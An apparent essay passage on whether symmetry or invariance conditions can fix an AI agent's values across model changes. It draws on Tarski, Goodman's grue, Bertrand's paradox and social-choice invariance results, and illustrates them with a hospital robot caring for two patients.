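Suppose a hospital robot looks after two patients, Ann and Ben, and each is either well or ill.

| Group | Orbits | What U may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 permutations of the four states | All four states together | Nothing |
| The identity and the swap of Ann with Ben | Both well; one well; neither well | How many patients are well |
| The identity and the reversal of Ben's health | Ann well; Ann ill | Whether Ann is well |
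| The identity alone | Each state by itself | Everything |

The swap and the reversal each give a two-member group, and the two groups have the same algebraic structure. But invariance under the swap makes the patients count equally, while invariance under the reversal makes Ben count for nothing. None of the groups can make the robot prefer health to illness, because invariance doesn't limit how U ranks the orbits. A group that permits U also permits −U, which reverses every preference.

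An invariance condition excludes some utility function only if at least one orbit contains two or more states. Imposing such a condition therefore assumes that the differences between states in the same orbit don't matter. Without any such assumption, the condition excludes nothing, much as Kretschmann said of general covariance.

The argument also applies to value updates. We can put the states of M0 and M1 into one set and treat U0 and U1 as a single function on it. When an agent learns about isotopes, the set contains the old state "carbon" and the new states "carbon-12" and "carbon-14". If the symmetry group puts all three in one orbit, carbon-14 must have the same value as carbon, whereas a group that gives carbon-14 its own orbit leaves its value open. The designer can't choose between the two groups without deciding whether carbon-14's two extra neutrons might matter.

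### The same pattern in logic and geometry

In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Felix Klein classified geometries by the transformations that leave their notions unchanged. The logician Alfred Tarski extended this idea to logic in a 1966 lecture, published as *What are Logical Notions?* (Tarski, 1986). School geometry allows uniform changes of size, so it can't distinguish a metre from a yard. Affine geometry also allows uneven stretching, which makes all triangles equivalent, although a triangle still differs from a quadrangle. Topology allows any continuous deformation, so a polygon is equivalent to a circle, but one triangle still differs from two separate triangles.

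Tarski considered the largest symmetry group, which contains every permutation of everything there is, and proposed calling a notion "logical" if all of these permutations leave it unchanged. No individual meets this condition, and the only classes that do are the class of everything and the empty class. An agent's acceptable states form a class, so if every permutation had to leave that class unchanged, the agent would have to accept every state or none.

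Tarski then asked whether being a member of a set is a logical notion, and answered "As you wish". If we start with individuals and build sets out of them, a permutation of the individuals carries the sets along with it and preserves membership. If we put individuals and sets into one domain and permute them freely, membership isn't preserved. Both approaches allow "all permutations", but of different things, so even the largest group depends on an ontology.

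The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, not its qualities. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would leave us knowing little more than how many things there are. Suppose the world's structure is that one object is linked to three others, which aren't linked to each other. Take any four objects and name them a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links the first object to each of the others and makes no other links, so any four objects have the required structure. Russell could exclude such relations as unimportant, but structure alone doesn't determine which relations are important.

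De Blanc's method largely avoids Newman's objection because it compares models by definite relations, namely where each action leads and what the sensors show. De Blanc left open the case where the agent acquires new motors and sensors. Someone would then have to match the new signals with the old ones before requiring "the same structure" would rule out much.

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about predictions. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines until later.

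Suppose a robot has learned to collect green stones, and its designer requires that its taste stay the same after the date. In our vocabulary, it must go on collecting green stones. But suppose the robot's vocabulary has "grue" and "bleen" (defined the same way with the colours exchanged) in place of "green" and "blue". In those terms, its taste stays the same if it goes on collecting grue stones and changes if it goes on collecting green ones. Goodman's solution was to trust words like "green" because people have used them in many past predictions. That record can't help much with a new ontology, whose terms nobody has used before.

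### Straws and pebbles

In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The *principle of indifference* tells us to treat alternatives as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. Bertrand showed that it gives at least three answers:

- If one end of the chord is fixed and all angles are equally likely, the probability is 1/3.
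- If all distances between the chord and the centre are equally likely, it is 1/2.
- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, it is 1/4.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought symmetry could determine the right answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he points out that Bertrand's question doesn't specify the observer's line of sight or the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on any of them. Rotational symmetry means the density of chord midpoints can depend only on distance r from the centre. Symmetry under changes of scale makes that density proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive q, so the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. This rules out the first of Bertrand's methods but allows the other two, with q = 1 and q = 2. Symmetry under changes of position requires q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws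 onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the 128 chords they recorded fitted the prediction.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the same three symmetries can produce any of Bertrand's answers, depending on how someone selects the chord. Jaynes had straws in mind. If the circle moves a little, the same straw cuts it in a different chord with a different midpoint. But people could instead scatter pebbles and let each pebble inside the circle mark the midpoint of a chord. For the pattern of pebbles to be the same wherever the circle lies, they must be spread evenly over the floor, and the answer is then 1/4.

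Drory concludes that the experiment didn't confirm an independent argument, because Jaynes's mathematics described straw-throwing from the start. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, says there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to separate Bertrand's question into several, and the other, which Jaynes used, is to try to show that it has a single answer.

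The claim that moving the circle makes no difference is incomplete until someone specifies whether the random objects are lines or points. Similarly, a designer who requires an agent's values to be invariant under some change must specify what kinds of objects the agent's world contains.

### When the group settles the ethics

In social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one ranking, the choice of symmetry can decide between rival moral theories. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen introduced a framework in which a planner ranks options using numbers for how well off each person would be. An invariance condition specifies which changes to the numbers must not affect the ranking.

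Suppose option A gives two people 10 and 0, and option B gives them 4 and 4. A ranks higher by total, while B ranks higher by what the worse-off person gets. The table shows what happens when someone changes the scales.

| Change of scale | A | B | Higher sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0 | 4, 4 | A | B |
| Divide the first person's numbers by 5 | 2, 0 | 0.8, 4 | B | B |
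| Take the square root of every number | 3.2, 0 | 2, 2 | B | B |
| Add 20 to the second person's numbers | 10, 20 | 4, 24 | A | A |

The planner can't rely on the sum if the square roots describe people's well-being just as accurately as the original numbers, or on the minimum if each person's zero point is arbitrary.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that this choice can settle the matter. They require that the ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities in those two options, that it not depend on who is who, and that an option be better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. They then add one of two invariance conditions.

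Suppose the planner can compare different people's gains but not their levels. Everyone's utilities then share a unit, but each person's zero point is arbitrary. The only rule that meets all the conditions is the utilitarian one, which adds up the utilities. If the planner can instead compare levels but not gains, applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities must make no difference. With two further axioms, the only remaining rule is *leximin*, which favours the option that is better for the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off, and so on. The utilitarian rule also satisfies those two axioms, so the two theories differ only in the invariance condition.

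A larger group has a more drastic effect. If the planner can't compare people at all, the group contains every way of applying an increasing function to each person's numbers separately. Kenneth Arrow's theorem then implies that one person must be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

One of the two further axioms says that people who are indifferent between all the options shouldn't affect the ranking. The other says that the rule isn't *leximax*, which mirrors leximin but gives priority to the best-off. d'Aspremont and Gevers had to exclude leximax by name because it has the same symmetries as leximin. Similarly, in the hospital example, any symmetry group that excluded a robot that wanted patients to be ill would also exclude one that wanted them to be well.

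They also suggest that a planner who can compare people at all can naturally compare both levels and gains. The ranking then only has to stay the same when each person's utility x is replaced by a + bx, with b > 0 and the same a and b for everyone. Both the sum and leximin meet this condition, so this smaller group can no longer be used to choose between them.

### Whether measurement should constrain ethics

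Critics have questioned the step from measurement to ethics. In Sen's framework, a few standard conditions ensure that the ranking of options depends only on each option's list of utilities. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* credits this result to d'Aspremont and Gevers and to Sen. But a list of utilities doesn't include the scale they were measured on.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, show why this matters. Suppose option x gives two people well-being levels of 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 and 50. A planner chooses the option with the larger total unless someone falls below a threshold of 30, in which case the planner favours the worse-off person. The planner therefore chooses x. If everyone's well-being then halves, to 20 and 35 in x and 25 and 25 in y, the planner switches to y.

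Now suppose a statistician halves the unit of measurement. The numbers are again 40 and 70, and 50 and 50, although nobody is better off. The threshold becomes 60 in the new units, so the planner should still choose y. But a rule that uses only the numbers must treat this case like the first one and choose x. Sen noticed in 1977 that his framework couldn't distinguish a real increase in everyone's welfare from a smaller unit. Morreau and Weymark solve the problem by attaching a scale to each person's numbers and requiring invariance only when the scale alone has changed.

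In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) works directly with levels of well-being rather than numbers, so an invariance condition concerns real changes in people's lives. Under one such condition, if x is better than y, then x must still be better after both options become twice as good for everyone. Someone who thinks inequality matters more when people are poor could reasonably reject this condition.

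Nebel also describes a rule that is neither leximin nor leximax but still uses only comparisons of levels, not the sizes of gains. It first counts how many people are above some special level, then uses leximin to break ties. If the special level lies between 4 and 10, the rule prefers A to B, because one person in A is above it and nobody in B is. He compares the rule to a collector who wants only rocks above a certain point on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness but doesn't measure how much harder one is than another.

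This rule fails d'Aspremont and Gevers's invariance condition because an increasing transformation of everyone's well-being could move the first person in A from above the special level to below it, which would change the ranking. McFadzean's ban on privileged terms would rule out the special level, as it would the pointer to a favoured heater, but that ban needs its own justification.

Nebel considers a general principle called "Automorphism Invariance", on which a rearrangement of levels of well-being that preserves all the relations between them must not affect the ranking of options. One might defend it by arguing that nobody could detect such a rearrangement. Some philosophers reject certain undetectable differences in physics on similar grounds, denying, for example, that everything could have twice its actual mass. But they can work out which differences are undetectable because they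 already know the laws from physicists. In ethics, people disagree about the laws, and if one level of well-being really is special, moral judgments could help to reveal it. Nebel accepts that theories without special levels are simpler, and counts this as a reason to prefer them when other things are equal.

His argument adds a second gap to the original objection. An agent might know every automorphism of its world model and still lack a reason to give equal value to the states those automorphisms exchange.

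### Where a less arbitrary group might come from

A designer could take the group from the model's dynamics instead of choosing it by hand. Suppose the hospital robot can treat Ann or Ben, and each treatment has a 50% chance of curing that patient if they are ill. Patients who are well stay well. Swapping "ill" and "well" for Ben is not a symmetry of this model, because treatment can make him well but never ill. The designer would therefore rule out the group under which Ben's health didn't matter.

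However, they don't clearly support the group that makes the patients equal. If the actions keep their names, as in de Blanc's models, swapping Ann and Ben isn't a symmetry either, because treating Ann never cures Ben. The only automorphism is then the identity, so U can give Ben no weight. If the actions can change names along with the patients, as Ravindran and Barto allow, and any sensor readings change to match, the swap is a symmetry and the patients must count equally. So the designer still has to decide whether the names of actions are part of the structure. And if Ben's chance of a cure were 49%, the swap would fail even with renaming, though few people would think his claim to equal treatment depends on how well he responds to a drug.

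The dynamics also describe only the states the model already contains. A model that doesn't record pain can't have a symmetry that preserves or ignores it. In the example of the two identical rooms, the dynamics supply a symmetry that the programmer would reject because one of the rooms is hers.

Alternatively, the world itself may favour some distinctions. The philosopher David Lewis defended this view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). If any class of things counts as a property, then properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). He therefore singled out a small set of *natural* properties, which mark real similarities and help to explain causes and laws. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, the distinction became central to his thinking about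 language in the 1980s. If people's use of a word fits several meanings, the more natural one is a better candidate, so "green" means green and not grue.

This would also give Russell a way to exclude Newman's relation between alphabets. For a value update, it suggests that an old term should keep its most natural meaning in the new model. But the distinctions people value are often not the natural ones. The difference between carbon-12 and carbon-14 matters in physics, but the diamond collector may not care about it. A mother cares a great deal whether a letter is from her daughter or is a perfect forgery, even though both may be made of the same paper and ink. The agent would also need a list of natural properties, which it would presumably take from its best current theory and have to revise whenever it adopted a new model. McFadzean rejects any invariant that relies on "real joints in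 nature", because he thinks it brings in an ontology under another name.

An agent that doesn't know which group is right could instead keep several and give each a probability. Nobody appears to have worked out such a scheme for value updates, and one difficulty is how to choose the probabilities. Suppose the agent has four states. If it treats all 15 partitions of those states into orbits as equally likely, any two given states share an orbit with probability 1/3. If it treats all 30 groups as equally likely, the probability is 16/30, or a little over half. This is Bertrand's problem again, because the answer depends on what the agent takes the equally likely alternatives to be.

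The agent must also combine the utility functions that go with the different groups. Suppose one group leads to a utility function that gives option A 10 and option B 4, while another gives A 0 and B 4. If the groups are equally likely, A has the higher average, 5 against 4. Dividing the first function by 5 doesn't change how it ranks gambles, but it changes the averages to 1 for A and 2.4 for B. The functions themselves don't fix a common scale, so someone has to decide how to compare them, as with the two people in the social choice example. The agent could instead judge each option by its lowest score, as in Armstrong's proposal for cautious behaviour. It would then choose B, but this method also needs a common scale and a common zero.

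Uncertainty about the symmetry group is still useful if the agent can ask questions. If it has two candidate groups, it can look for a pair of states that only one of them treats as equal, and ask people about that pair. This won't find the right group if it isn't one of the candidates.

Finally, people could choose the symmetry group themselves and say so. *Alignment from equivariance II* takes this view. It puts "details" in quotation marks because what counts as a detail is subjective, and it leaves the decision to "the agents in charge (us!)". Designers already make similar decisions when they pick an anchor, divide data into environments or split the observables that define a natural latent.

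This reply accepts the objection but leaves open who "us" refers to. Ann, Ben and the hospital's accountant might want different symmetry groups. It also assumes that people understand what they are approving. If a group merges n states into k orbits, people have to accept at least n − k equalities, and the rest follow. Swapping Ann and Ben requires one equality, but a model with a million states and a thousand orbits requires 999,000. People would therefore have to approve a general rule and could check only a sample of its consequences. The chain of pennies, in which each step seemed harmless, shows that a rule can look acceptable in every sampled case and still be wrong.

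### A use for symmetries that aren't neutral

None of these replies provides a neutral group, and the partition argument shows that no neutral group could exclude anything. The objection therefore defeats the claim that symmetry can select an agent's values without any prior judgment about what matters, but a group chosen for a good reason may still be useful.

With 20 patients instead of two, the hospital model has 1,048,576 combinations of health and illness. If the designer decides that patients count equally, the utility function can depend only on how many are well, so 21 numbers are enough to specify it. This is a moral decision, but the designer makes it once, in a sentence that other people can read and dispute. Someone who wrote out a million utilities would also be deciding how much each patient counts, but readers would find that decision much harder to see.

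The objection is more damaging when a new model replaces the old one completely. If M1 only refines M0, people can ask whether each split matters. In a replacement, they may not understand the new states, and they can't list the orbits in advance. They would have to choose a rule that produces a group from whatever model comes next, such as "use its automorphisms". The hospital example shows how much the result of such a rule can depend on a technical detail, like whether actions keep their names.

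Choosing too large a group is also harder to correct than choosing one that is too small. A group that is too large forces the agent to ignore a distinction that people care about, and no amount of feedback can correct this while the constraint remains in place. Lang and Forré's symmetric model fails in this way if the person watching the button cares which row it is in. If the group is too small, the agent can still learn from feedback which states are alike, though it will need more feedback to do so. A designer who is unsure could therefore start with a small group and enlarge it as people confirm that particular differences don't matter. However, the constraint doesn't protect Ben until people confirm that he and Ann count equally.
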